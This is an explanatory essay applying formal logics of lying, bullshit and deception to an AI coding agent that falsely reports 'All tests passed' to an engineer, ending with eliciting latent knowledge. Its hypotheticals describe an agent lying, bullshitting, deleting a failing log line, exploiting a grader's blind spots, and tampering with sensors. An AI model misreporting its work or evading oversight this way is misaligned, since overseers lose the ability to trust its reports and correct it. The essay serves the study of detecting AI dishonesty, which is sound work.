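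Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that closure under consequence is unrealistic. In the logic, an agent that believes test 17 failed also believes that not all the tests passed. A language model might process the line about test 17 without drawing that conclusion. Its report "All tests passed" would then be careless but honest, yet it would be insincere under the logic. The logic also can't represent an agent that writes conflicting summaries to confuse the engineer, because communicating both p and ¬p would amount to communicating a contradiction, which the axioms forbid.

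### Lies and bullshit

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | C_ab p ∧ B_a p |
| Lie about truth | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p |
| Lie about truthfulness | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p |
| Bullshit | C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p |
| Lie with an objective r | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b r ∧ ¬B_a B_b r ∧ B_a B_b (p → r) |
| Deception by lying | (lie about truth) ⇒ B_b p |

A lie about truth fits the traditional definition of lying. The agent tells the engineer that all the tests passed, believes that they didn't, and intends her to believe that they did. The formula doesn't require p to be false, so Sartre's prisoner still counts as a liar.

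An earlier paper by Caminada, *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, gives a simpler formula, in which the speaker utters p and *knows* that p is false. Nobody can know something that isn't true, so Sartre's prisoner would not be lying by this formula. The formula also doesn't mention a hearer, so an agent that knowingly wrote a false report would be lying whether or not the engineer had seen the log, and even if there were no engineer.

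A lie about truthfulness differs from a lie about truth only in what the speaker intends. The agent intends the engineer to believe that *it* believes the tests passed, as the crime boss does with his henchman. Mahon's broader definition covers any statement that meets either formula. Other philosophers' definitions can be written in the same way, and *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) formulates and compares twelve.

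Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked the published modal-logic definitions of lying against five conditions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Four come from the traditional definition, and the fifth is that a lie doesn't have to succeed. Only the formula for a lie about truth met all five. But the conditions require the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the statement itself, so no definition that allows lies about truthfulness or bald-faced lies could have passed.

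"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for whether they are true. In the formula, the speaker believes neither p nor ¬p. An agent is bullshitting if its log broke off before the results and it reports "All tests passed" anyway. It needn't intend the engineer to believe the report. According to Caminada, bullshitters often care more about appearing knowledgeable than about having a particular statement believed.

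Caminada's example is a financial adviser paid by the hour, who earns the same whatever he recommends as long as he seems to know his subject. A client could test him on a small part of the subject that she knows well. His best strategy would then be to find out what his clients are likely to know and be careful only there. An agent could use the same strategy when an engineer grades it on questions she can answer herself.

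Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who communicates a statement and intends the hearer to believe it must be sincere, lying about truth or bullshitting. A tester who has shown that an agent didn't believe its report therefore hasn't yet shown that it lied. She also has to find out whether the agent believed that a test had failed or had no belief either way. An answer of "I don't know" to a neutral question suggests bullshit.

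#### Reports with several statements

Agents usually report many things at once, and a theorem of the logic covers reports that combine sincere statements with a lie. Suppose an agent sincerely reports the results of 39 tests and lies about the fortieth, intending the engineer to believe all of it. The whole report is then a lie about truth, because the agent believes that the 40 statements aren't all true. But a report that is a lie may contain many sincere statements, so we can't infer that any particular statement in it is a lie.

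Bullshit combines differently, because statements that are each bullshit can together be a lie. Suppose the agent knows that one of two test suites failed but not which one, and it reports that each of them passed. Each statement is bullshit, because the agent has no belief about whether that suite passed. But it believes that they didn't both pass, so if it intends the engineer to believe both statements, together they are a lie about truth. A tester who scored the report one statement at a time would miss the lie.

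### Where the hearer's beliefs come in

In the formula for a lie about truth, the engineer's belief appears only inside the agent's intention. Whether the agent told such a lie therefore doesn't depend on what the engineer actually believes or what the agent thinks she believes. A tester can establish the lie without examining the engineer's beliefs, but needs evidence of what the agent wanted the engineer to believe.

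A lie with an objective also depends on what the speaker thinks the hearer believes. Let r be the statement that the code is ready for release. The agent wants the engineer to believe r and doesn't think she believes it yet. It thinks she believes that r is true if all the tests passed. So it tells her that they passed, although it believes that they didn't.

An agent can satisfy the formula without wanting the overseer to believe the report itself. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he thinks she is cooking, as long as he accepts that she can't talk.

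This definition has two weaknesses when the overseer already has a view. One is that it requires the agent not to think that the engineer already believes r, because Sakama and colleagues reason that the agent would otherwise have no reason to lie. But suppose a colleague has told the engineer that the suite passed, and she thinks the code is ready but is about to open the log. The agent then has a good reason to lie to keep her from finding out. The definition excludes this lie, though it may still be a lie about truth.

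The other weakness comes from the "if ... then" in B_a B_b (p → r). In this logic, p → r is true whenever p is false. An engineer who believes that a test failed therefore also believes that if all the tests passed, the code is ready, and that if they all passed, the code is not ready. So if the agent thinks the engineer knows about the failure, this part of the formula holds whatever r is. It is meant to express the agent's reason for expecting the lie to work, but it holds automatically when the agent has least reason to expect that. A better formula would link hearing the report to coming to believe r.

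Sakama and colleagues mention a second version, in which the hearer draws her conclusion from the speaker's belief in p instead of from p itself. This fits the detectably informed engineer, who knows that a test failed but doesn't realise that the agent knows this too. The agent might want her to conclude that its log reader is broken, and expect her to do so because she thinks it believes all the tests passed.

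#### Deception as a result

The formula for deception by lying adds the engineer's actual belief. The sign ⇒ means that one thing is a consequence of another and that both are true. The agent deceives the engineer by lying if it tells a lie about truth and, as a consequence, she believes that all the tests passed.

Suppose she already believed the tests had passed. Sakama and colleagues say that the lie deceives her if it contributes to her *continuing* to believe this, but it is less clear that their formula captures the idea. They count "p ⇒ q" as true if q is true in all of certain selected worlds where p is true. Here, that condition covers only worlds in which the agent lies. By itself, it doesn't compare them with worlds in which the agent says nothing, so it may not distinguish an engineer who was about to check the log from one who would never have opened it. Sakama and colleagues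 only sketch this part of the theory and refer to other work for the formal details.

Barry O'Neill's earlier definition of deception, from 2003, doesn't require the deceiver to cause the other person's belief. It can be written I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p. Here, the agent wants the engineer to believe that all the tests passed, the agent believes that not all of them did, and the engineer believes that they all did. If the agent hasn't sent its report yet, and the engineer believes the tests passed because her colleague misread the log, the agent is already deceiving her by O'Neill's definition. Sakama and colleagues find this odd, since nothing the agent did gave her the belief.

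Heidenreich makes the same criticism, saying that the definition lacks an "evidence condition" requiring the deceiver to provide whatever leads the other person to the false belief. In one of his examples, an estate agent dresses like an experienced professional to seem like one. If a customer believes he is an expert only because a friend told her so, he hasn't deceived her. An evaluation that records only the AI agent's aim and the engineer's final belief has the same gap as O'Neill's formula, so it would count a false belief caused by the engineer's colleague as the AI agent's deception.

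### Eight kinds of deception

*The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) formalises the kinds of deception that Chisholm and Feehan had distinguished, using a logic of action and belief developed by Pörn and others. Heidenreich sets out the resulting eight formulas, which use two more operators. E_a q means that a brings q about, and F_a q means that a lets q remain true.

In every formula, the speaker believes that p is false. The speaker either tells the hearer p, which is deception by commission, or fails to tell her ¬p, which is deception by omission. Either of these can have four results:

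| Result | What happens to the engineer |
|---|---|
| E_a B_b p | She comes to believe that all the tests passed |
| F_a B_b p | She goes on believing it |
| E_a ¬B_b ¬p | She stops believing that one failed |
| F_a ¬B_b ¬p | She remains without the belief that one failed |

Heidenreich uses an arrow to link what the speaker does to what results. The arrow has to mean that the result came about through what the speaker said or left unsaid. If it were an ordinary "if ... then", each formula for commission would be true of any agent that had said nothing.

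Sakama and Caminada describe deception as a nonmonotonic form of reasoning about causes, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. Caminada's earlier paper explains why this matters. If you tell someone that Tweety is a bird but not that Tweety is a penguin, she will probably conclude, wrongly, that Tweety can fly. In ordinary logic, leaving out a premise could not lead her to a new conclusion, because it can only reduce what she can infer.

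An agent can mislead an engineer by truthfully reporting that all the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, passed. If it leaves out a failure in the tests of how those pieces work together, she may conclude that the whole suite passed. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig call this a half-truth when the speaker believes the statement, expects the hearer to draw a false conclusion from it, intends her to do so and doesn't correct her. They rank half-truths as the least serious of four kinds of dishonesty, followed by withholding information, bullshit and lies, and recommend that agents use the mildest kind that will achieve their aim. If an agent follows this rule, telling a half-truth doesn't necessarily mean that it would also lie. But the rule is a proposal for how agents should behave, so a tester can't assume that a given agent follows it.

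The eight formulas are narrower than Chisholm and Feehan's account in one respect. If an agent deletes the failing line before the engineer opens the log, it has actively stopped her from learning the truth. But it hasn't told her that the tests passed, so the formulas can only classify the deletion as an omission. Heidenreich criticises the formulas for lacking an evidence condition, which they would need here to identify the deletion as the act that kept her from finding out.

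The formulas are also broader than the later ones on a point that philosophers dispute, because they allow an engineer who has no belief about the tests to count as deceived. In the 2014 paper, withholding information deceives her only if she ends up with a false belief. If an agent concealed the failure and left her with no opinion, two testers using the different definitions could therefore disagree about whether it had deceived her.

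### Lying to an engineer who openly knows

Sakama and colleagues remark that the crime boss can't intend his henchman to believe there are no informants, because the boss knows that the henchman is one. This suggests a general rule that a speaker can't lie about a fact to someone they know is already aware of it. A model with three worlds, x, y and z, is enough to show that the axioms don't imply this rule. Each entry in the table gives the world an arrow leads to.

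| World | Did all the tests pass? | Agent's belief | Engineer's belief | Agent's intention | Agent's communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | No | x | x | y | z |
| y | No | x | z | y | z |
| z | Yes | z | z | z | z |

Suppose x is the actual world, where a test has failed. The agent's and the engineer's belief arrows both lead from x back to x, so both believe that the test failed. Each also believes that the other believes it, and so on without end, so the engineer is openly informed.

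The agent's communication arrow leads from x to z, where all the tests passed, so it communicates p. Its intention arrow leads to y, and the engineer's belief arrow leads from y to z, so the agent intends her to believe p. Since it also believes that p is false, all three parts of the formula hold, and the agent is lying to someone who openly knows the truth.

The model also has to obey the rules of the logic. There must be at least one arrow of each kind from every world, and here there is exactly one, which makes the other rules easy to check. Following a person's belief arrow twice must lead to the same world as following it once, and following their belief arrow and then their intention arrow must lead to the same world as following the intention arrow alone. For example, the agent's belief arrow leads from y to x, and its intention arrow leads to y from both x and y. Similar rules apply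 when a communication arrow follows the speaker's belief or intention arrow. They hold because the communication arrow leads to z from every world.

The model is complete once the engineer's intention arrows match her belief arrows and all other communication arrows lead to z. Every axiom is then true in the model. Anything that follows from the axioms must also be true there, so the axioms can't imply that such a lie is impossible.

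Sakama and colleagues define an optional condition called rational balance, under which someone who believes a statement doesn't intend to stop believing it. This doesn't rule out the lie either, because it concerns only the speaker's own beliefs, and the agent intends to change the engineer's. The model already satisfies the condition, since the agent has the same beliefs at y, the situation it intends, as it has at x.

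#### The missing premise

We could rule out the lie by adding the premise that nobody intends what they believe will not happen, written B_a ¬q → ¬I_a q. Suppose the agent believes that the engineer believes a test failed. It also believes that her beliefs are consistent, so it believes that she does not believe that all the tests passed. By the new premise, it then can't intend her to believe that they all passed, so its report isn't a lie about truth.

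The same reasoning rules out a lie about truthfulness to an openly informed engineer, because the agent knows that she knows what it believes. The reasoning doesn't rule out such a lie to the detectably informed engineer, who might still take the false report for an honest mistake.

Viebahn relied on a similar premise to argue that the witness Bill doesn't intend to deceive the investigator. The premise is reasonable for people who think clearly about what they are doing. For an AI system, it is an extra assumption about how the system's aims relate to its expectations, and a tester would need evidence for it.

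Even if the premise is true, it is easy to apply too widely. An engineer who now believes that a test failed might change her mind after hearing the agent's report. The agent could say that her dashboard is out of date and intend to convince her. The logic can't distinguish her beliefs before the report from her beliefs after it. Sakama and colleagues say that they mean her belief when the agent communicates, and that a temporal or dynamic logic would represent changes of belief better. So the premise rules out the lie only if the agent thinks the report won't change her mind.

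### Reports about the agent's own beliefs

Suppose the agent says "I believe that all tests passed" instead of "All tests passed." The statement is now B_a p. In a lie about truth, the agent intends the engineer to believe this statement, written I_a B_b B_a p. In a lie about truthfulness, it intends her to believe that it believes the statement, written I_a B_b B_a B_a p.

These two intentions are equivalent in this logic. If the agent believes p, it believes that it believes p, by the first introspection axiom. If it doesn't believe p, it believes that it doesn't, by the second introspection axiom, and since its beliefs are consistent, it doesn't believe that it believes p. So B_a B_a p and B_a p always have the same truth value, and one can replace the other anywhere in a formula. The two definitions are otherwise the same, so every lie about truth on "I believe p" is also a lie about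 truthfulness, and vice versa.

The same argument applies to "I intend to finish the task", because the axioms also give an agent perfect knowledge of its intentions. It doesn't apply to "I ran every test", which is about something the agent did in the world. For that statement, the agent can tell a lie about truthfulness that isn't a lie about truth.

Sakama and colleagues consider the common assumption that anyone who communicates a statement also communicates that they believe it. They prove that under this assumption, a lie about truthfulness on p is a lie about truth on "I believe p". This result affects how a tester should classify a lie about truthfulness to the detectably informed engineer. She is informed about the tests but not about the agent's belief, which is what the agent is lying about. To be informed about that belief, she would need evidence such as the agent's written reasoning.

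Sakama and colleagues also prove that nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. To do so, an agent would have to believe neither that it believes p nor that it doesn't believe p. But if it doesn't believe that it believes p, then it doesn't believe p, and by the second introspection axiom it believes that it doesn't. So an agent that says "I believe p" and intends the engineer to accept it is either sincere or lying.

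In this logic, a liar always believes that it is lying. So if an agent tells a lie about truth and adds "I am not lying", intending the engineer to believe that as well, it lies a second time.

All these results depend on perfect introspection, and whether language models have anything like it is an empirical question. Without it, an agent might lack the belief that all the tests passed and also have no view about whether it has that belief. If it then said "I believe they passed" because that is what agents usually say, its report would be bullshit. An agent might also be wrong about its own beliefs and give an honest but inaccurate report.

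The agent could also tell one of the two kinds of lie without the other. Suppose a tool that reads the agent's internal states shows the engineer that the agent believes a test failed. The agent knows she has seen this but still says, "I believe they all passed." It can't expect her to accept that statement, but it might hope she will think it sincerely misjudges its own beliefs. That would be a lie about truthfulness but not a lie about truth, and the engineer would again be detectably informed, this time about the agent's beliefs.

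## How a false report changes the beliefs of different listeners: dynamic logic

The logic of Sakama and colleagues can define a lie, but it doesn't separate what the engineer believes before the report from what she believes after it. Dynamic epistemic logic separates the two by treating a statement as an operation that takes everyone's current beliefs and produces their beliefs after hearing it. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues applied this method to lying in *On the Logic of Lying* (2012).

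### Before the report

The first listener is the uninformed engineer. The agent ran the test suite and saw a test fail. The engineer doesn't know the result, but she and the agent both know that the agent does. Two possible worlds are enough to describe this. In world F, which is the actual world, a test failed, and in world P all the tests passed.

Arrows again lead from each world to the worlds that fit what someone believes there. The agent saw the result, so its arrows lead from F to F and from P to P. The engineer can't tell which world she is in, so her arrows lead from each world to both. She believes only what is true in both worlds. She therefore believes neither that the tests passed nor that one failed, but she believes that the agent knows which happened.

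The example assumes that she holds that last belief. If she thought the agent might not know how the run went, the model would need more worlds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare the simpler situation to that of a witness giving an alibi. The court assumes the witness knows whether the accused was at home that evening, even though nobody can check her answer.

### The report as an event

The usual way to model an announcement is to remove every world in which it is false. This works well for true announcements. If the suite had passed and the agent had said so, removing F would leave the engineer with only P. But here F is the actual world, so removing it would leave the model without an actual world.

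Van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore describe the report using two possible *events*. In both, the agent says "All tests passed." Event L can happen only in a world where the agent believes that a test failed, and event T only in a world where all the tests passed.

L is what actually happens, and the agent knows it, so the agent's arrow leads from L to L. The engineer believes the report, so her arrow leads from L to T. From T, both arrows lead back to T.

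The next step is to pair each world with each event.

| World and event | Can the event happen in that world? |
|---|---|
| F and L | Yes, because the agent believes there that a test failed |
| F and T | No, because a test failed |
| P and L | No, because the agent believes there that all the tests passed |
| P and T | Yes |

The two surviving pairs, FL and PT, are the worlds of the new model, and FL is the actual one. An arrow leads from one pair to another only if there was an arrow between the two worlds and between the two events. The agent's arrow from FL to FL meets this condition, so the agent still believes that a test failed. The engineer has no arrow from FL to FL because, although she thought F was possible, she doesn't think L happened. Her only arrow from FL leads to PT.

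In PT, all the tests passed and the agent believes that they did. The engineer therefore now has a false belief about the tests and another about the agent, so the lie has worked both as a lie about truth and as a lie about truthfulness. Van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* notes that in a similar case the listener even believes that the two of them now have a common belief in the statement. But the agent believes that it is in FL, where the engineer holds a false belief, so it knows that she is misinformed.

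To update the engineer's beliefs, we only need to delete her arrows to worlds where the statement is false. We must leave the agent's arrows unchanged, because applying the same rule to the agent would make it believe its own lie.

### When the listener already believes that a test failed

If the engineer is openly informed, the model needs only one world, F, with an arrow from F to itself for the agent and another for the engineer. L can happen in F and T can't, so FL is the only pair. The agent keeps its arrow. The engineer loses hers because she has no arrow from L to L and the pair PT doesn't exist, so she considers no world possible.

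She believes whatever is true in all the worlds her arrows lead to. If there are no such worlds, every statement meets that condition, so she believes that all the tests passed and that one failed, and that she should release the code and that she shouldn't. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that a listener's beliefs collapse in this way exactly when she already believed the reported statement was false.

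The beliefs of the privately informed and detectably informed engineers therefore become inconsistent too. The cases differ in what the agent believes about the engineer. If she saw the failure on a dashboard that the agent doesn't know about, the agent still takes her to be uninformed. By the same calculation, it then believes that she thinks the tests passed, when in fact her beliefs have become inconsistent.

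Van Ditmarsch and colleagues see support here for Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying in politics destroys people's sense of what is true. The fit is loose, because Arendt was describing people who refuse to believe anything, while this listener believes everything. The collapse can also happen without lying, since a misinformed engineer who believes that the tests passed loses all her arrows when she hears the truth. The cause is the assumption that a listener accepts whatever she hears and never gives up a belief.

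### Three kinds of listener

Van Ditmarsch keeps this credulous listener and adds two others. A sceptical listener accepts a statement only if it is consistent with what she already believes. A belief-revising listener accepts the statement and drops any beliefs that conflict with it.

| Listener | After the false report, if she had no view | After the false report, if she believed that a test failed |
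|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes that all the tests passed | Believes everything, including contradictions |
| Sceptical | Believes that all the tests passed | Still believes that one failed |
| Belief-revising | Believes that all the tests passed | Believes that all the tests passed, unless she *knew* that one failed |

All three kinds of listener respond alike if they had no view beforehand. This case fits the condition van Ditmarsch suggests for a successful lie, in which the speaker believes the statement is false, the listener thinks it might be true, and they share a common belief that the speaker knows the answer and the listener doesn't. An uninformed overseer fits this description of the listener fairly well. A misinformed engineer also ends up with the same beliefs whichever kind of listener she is, because she already believed what the report states.

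The sceptical listener can learn something from a lie he rejects. Van Ditmarsch's example is an old riddle in which Anne and Bill are each privately told a whole number, zero or higher. They know that the numbers differ by one. Anne is told 2 and Bill is told 3. Anne says, "I know your number." Only someone with 0 could know that at the start. Bill knows that Anne has 2 or 4, so he knows she is lying.

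The failed lie gives Bill some reason to think that Anne has 2. If she had 4, she would know that Bill had 3 or 5 and couldn't believe her. If she has 2, then as far as she knew, Bill might have had 1, in which case he would have thought that she might have 0. Similarly, an engineer who has seen the failing test and hears "All tests passed" gets some evidence that the agent thought she hadn't seen it. This evidence is only as good as her assumption that the agent wouldn't tell a lie it expected to fail.

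The sceptical engineer may conclude that the agent made an honest mistake, which van Ditmarsch describes as the charitable reading. In his formal model, however, the sceptic is undecided between an honest mistake, a lie and a bluff. "Bluff" is his term for what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit.

### Plausibility, and listeners who know better

A listener who revises her beliefs needs a way to decide which to give up. Van Ditmarsch uses a method from Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, in which a person ranks the worlds she can't rule out from most to least plausible. She believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds, but *knows* only what is true in all the worlds she ranked.

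The listener also ranks events by plausibility. In van Ditmarsch's version, she considers a truthful speaker most plausible, a bluffing speaker less plausible and a lying speaker least plausible. "Truthful" here means only that the speaker believes the statement. If the ranking of worlds and the ranking of events conflict, the ranking of events takes priority.

Suppose a colleague has told the engineer that a test failed. She believes him but can't rule out that he misread the log, so F is more plausible to her than P. Then the agent reports that all the tests passed, which would be a lie in F and the truth in P. Because the ranking of events takes priority, P with a truthful report becomes the most plausible possibility, and she now believes that the tests passed. She still considers F with a lying agent possible. If she later opens the log and sees the failure, only that possibility remains,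 and she believes that the test failed and that the agent lied.

If she had read the log before the report, there would have been no P for her to move to, and the lie about the tests would have failed. Her conclusion about the agent would depend on what else she could rule out. Suppose she thinks the agent may have read the failing line, or may have missed it and believes everything passed. The report is a lie in the first case and truthful in the second. She ranks truthful reports higher, so she attributes the report to an honest mistake. This is how a lie about truthfulness succeeds with the detectably informed engineer. If the agent has acknowledged the failing line in their conversation, she can rule out the second case and knows that it lied.

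With this ranking, she will believe there was a mistake unless she can rule one out completely, however likely she thought it was that the agent had read the line. Van Ditmarsch calls the ranking "about as charitable as we can be as an addressee", and it may describe ordinary conversation quite well. It would be a bad rule for someone investigating an agent's honesty, because she would excuse every false report that she couldn't prove was insincere. If she ranked lies above truthful reports, she would make the opposite error. The logic works with either ranking and gives no reason to prefer one.

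### Lies about what the listener believes

So far the report has been about the tests, and hearing it can't change whether they passed. But hearing a statement about the listener's own beliefs may change those beliefs. The philosopher G. E. Moore noted that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p". Logicians study a related sentence about the listener, such as "You don't know this, but all the tests passed."

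Suppose the agent tells the engineer, "The tests passed, and you don't know this." If the tests did pass and she is uninformed, the sentence is true when the agent says it. When she believes it, she comes to believe that the tests passed, which makes "you don't know this" false. She can't go on believing the whole sentence, since she would have to believe both that the tests passed and that she doesn't believe they did.

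Suppose a test failed and the agent says the same thing. The engineer again comes to believe that all the tests passed, so the agent has deceived her, although she doesn't believe the sentence it used. Van Ditmarsch counts this as a successful lie. A tester who wants to know whether the lie worked should therefore ask the engineer whether the tests passed. If the tester asks instead whether the agent's statement is true, the engineer could truthfully say no, because she *does* now think the tests passed.

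Saying the sentence twice makes a credulous listener's beliefs inconsistent. After the first time, she considers only one world possible, where the tests passed and she believes that they did. The sentence is false in that world, so the second time she rules it out too, and with no possible worlds left she believes everything. Yamada (2026) proves a general result in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*. If repeating a sentence always eventually makes it false whenever it starts out true, then there is a fixed number of repetitions after which every listener's beliefs are inconsistent.

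A false statement can also become true when someone hears it. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study such statements in *True Lies*. One such statement is "Either all the tests passed or you believe that they did." If a test failed and the engineer has no view, this is false. The sentence is false in F and true in P, so when she hears it she keeps only her arrows to P and believes that the tests passed. The second half is now true, which makes the whole sentence true, although the test still failed.

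| Before anyone hears it | Afterwards | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Successful | "All the tests passed" |
| True | False | Self-refuting | "All the tests passed and you don't believe it" |
| False | True | True lie | "All the tests passed or you believe that they did" |
| False | False | Impossible lie | "All the tests passed" |

The number riddle has a more natural example of a lie that becomes true than "either all the tests passed or you believe that they did", which nobody would write in a status report. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. This time Anne starts by saying truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, so he learns that she doesn't have 0. Bill then lies and says that he knows her number. Anne thinks he has 1 or 3. If he had 1, he would now know that she has 2, so she wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. If she had 4, she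 would have known that Bill was lying and couldn't have worked out his number. Bill can therefore infer from her announcement that she has 2, which makes his earlier claim true.

An agent could easily do the same by accident. It tells the engineer that it knows which test failed when it doesn't, and she replies, "Good, then start with test 17." If a tester now asks the agent a neutral question about which test failed, it will answer correctly because the engineer has just told it, and its earlier report will look honest. The tester needs to ask just before the point where the agent made the report, for instance in a separate copy of the conversation.

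Some false statements about a listener's ignorance are just polite. Van Ditmarsch imagines telling someone "You may not know that X is having a divorce" when he is sure they do know, to spare them having to admit it. An agent does something similar if it writes "You may not have seen this, but test 17 failed" to an engineer when it knows the engineer has the log open. Counting that alongside a false report that the test passed would be a mistake.

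### Liar's Dice, where nobody takes a statement at face value

All of these listeners are prepared to believe the agent. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also analyse the opposite case, using a version of Liar's Dice played with a coin. Two players stake a euro each. The first tosses the coin, looks at it and hides it from the second. She is betting on heads. If she announces tails, she loses her euro. If she announces heads, she adds a euro to her stake, and her opponent must either give up his euro or add another and challenge her. After a challenge they look at the coin, and the loser pays the winner two euros.

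Her best strategy is to announce heads whenever the coin shows heads, and also one time in three when it shows tails. His best strategy is to challenge two out of three announcements of heads. She then wins a third of a euro per round on average. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues' table of payoffs, she would win the same amount against this opponent if she were always honest, although they write that she would win only a sixth. She still benefits from lying, because if she never lied, he could safely stop challenging her, and her average winnings would fall to zero.

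Both players know that the rules allow any announcement, so in the logical model the speaker's announcement doesn't change what the listener believes about the coin, and he never acquires a false belief. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that a lie creates a false belief only if the listener thinks the speaker is telling the truth. An overseer who treated an agent's reports this way would not be deceived by them, but she would also learn nothing from the true ones.

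That is too pessimistic even for the game. With the best strategy, the first player announces heads in every round where the coin shows heads and in a third of the rounds where it shows tails. When she announces heads, the coin therefore shows heads three times out of four. Her opponent should raise his probability of heads from 50% to 75%, so he gains information even though he knows she sometimes lies. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge that their logical analysis is too crude to include this, and suggest adding probabilities to the updates.

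### Using these models to read an evaluation

If nobody intends something they believe won't happen, an agent can intend to deceive an informed engineer only if it thinks its report might change her mind. The update calculations show whether it can expect that, given the kind of listener it takes her to be. It can expect to change her mind about the failed test if it thinks she revises her beliefs and isn't certain about the failure, but not if it thinks she is sceptical.

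But the models don't represent the intention to deceive. Event L requires only that the agent believes its report is false, so the calculation is the same for an agent that fills in a compulsory box on a form and an agent that wants to fool the engineer. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that a second set of arrows, for preferences, could represent this intention, but they don't develop the idea.

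Degrees of belief are missing outside the game too. In van Ditmarsch's models, a listener believes a lie completely or not at all. An engineer might go from 90% sure that a test failed to 60% sure after the agent's report, and decide not to stop the release. None of the three kinds of listener does that. The sceptic still believes the test failed, and the belief-revising listener now believes it passed. The models also give no extra weight to repetition, so a second agent that confirms the report doesn't make the engineer any surer.

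Van Ditmarsch also points out that his agents can detect a lie but don't adapt their strategies afterwards. He suggests that models with a record of past exchanges could fix this. Without such a record, an engineer who has caught the agent in ten false reports still ranks its eleventh as most plausibly truthful.

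## When the AI and the overseer believe different things

So far, whenever the engineer believed a test had failed, she was right. But an overseer can also be sure of something false. Suppose her dashboard shows test 17 failed, and the agent reports that all the tests passed. The dashboard was last updated an hour ago, and since then the agent has fixed the bug and rerun the suite. The agent's report is honest and accurate, but it looks like a lie to the engineer. None of the five positions described earlier fits her, because in all of them the report is false.

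### Honest reports that contradict the overseer

Here the agent has information that the engineer lacks. Friedl and colleagues call a fact "latent" for someone who can't observe it and can at best infer it. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who worked it out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It stopped being latent for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position.

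Two observers may also draw different conclusions from the same data. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams all its camera pictures and laser distance measurements to a human who can't interpret the laser data. Similarly, an engineer and an agent might both have the same 40,000-line log open, but only the agent has worked out what it means.

They might also agree about every event and still disagree about the report, because they define their concepts differently. Suppose test 17 failed, ran again automatically and passed. The agent counts that as a pass and the engineer counts it as a failure. A short conversation could settle this, but other cases may be harder. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement of a research contest, raises the possibility that training gives a model kinds of understanding that human scientific inquiry could not reach with similar computing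 resources. A question in human terms might then match nothing in the model's picture of the world, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

Finally, the agent may be honestly mistaken. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but this time they wrongly report that the player is offside, and the referee rules accordingly. His decision is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better.

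Another referee suspects that his linesmen have taken bribes, though they are never wrong. A player scores from an onside position and the linesmen say so, but the referee ignores them and disallows the goal. He is honest too. He had the information he needed, but he made a mistake because he held a false belief about how the linesmen arrive at their reports.

An agent could make the same kind of mistake if it read the failing line but dismissed it as left over from an earlier run.

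### Two ways to misjudge a report

An overseer who compares reports with her own beliefs can mistake an honest disagreement for a lie. Someone who has watched the video replay knows that both referees' decisions were false, but she would be wrong to call either one a lie. The engineer with the old dashboard would make a worse mistake, because she would count a true report as a lie. If she then penalises the agent, she gives it a reason not to contradict her next time.

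The other error is to pass a report because it matches the engineer's own mistaken belief. Suppose someone has disabled the payment tests, and neither she nor the agent has noticed. The agent reports that the payment code passed its tests, and the engineer, who believes the same, marks the report as accurate. The report is honest but inaccurate. She would also have marked it as accurate if the agent had known the tests were disabled and told her what she expected to hear.

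This error may be common when the overseer is another AI model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that a judge scores a model higher when the two make similar mistakes. Mahran's explanation is that a judge can't notice an error if it can't tell the wrong answer from the right one. Asking the same judge several times doesn't help, since it has the same blind spots each time.

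### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train an AI to report what it knows, rather than what the overseer would have concluded anyway. It imagines a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks whichever actions lead to a future that looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen whatever really happened. In those cases, the model "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is getting it to tell us.

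*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* retells a popular version of the story, in which an AI operates the traps in a vault that holds a diamond. The developers want the AI to say truthfully whether a robber has taken the diamond, but the robber or the AI may have tampered with the cameras.

The part of the system that answers questions is called the reporter. The developers hope for a direct translator, which puts what the model believes into human terms. They may instead get a human simulator, which, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, translates only the observations and then infers the hidden facts as a human would. If the cameras show a diamond, it says the diamond is there.

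Suppose the engineer has 100 yes-or-no questions about a large change the agent made to her code overnight. She can check 80 of them and gets those right. For the other 20, which she can't check, the evidence she can see would lead her to the wrong answer every time. For simplicity, assume the agent believes the right answer to all 100.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 she can check | 80 | 80 |
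| Correct on the 20 she can't check | 20 | 0 |
| Matches her own opinion on those 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Score if she grades only the 80 | 80 out of 80 | 80 out of 80 |
| Score if she grades all 100 by her own opinion | 80 out of 100 | 100 out of 100 |

The 80 questions give her no reason to prefer either reporter. Grading the other 20 by her own opinion is worse, because the human simulator then scores higher than the direct translator.

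Better tools would help if they could settle the remaining questions. Suppose a slow and expensive audit could answer any of the 100 questions. If she audited ten at random, she would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20, which would expose the human simulator. The hard version of the problem involves questions that no available audit can answer.

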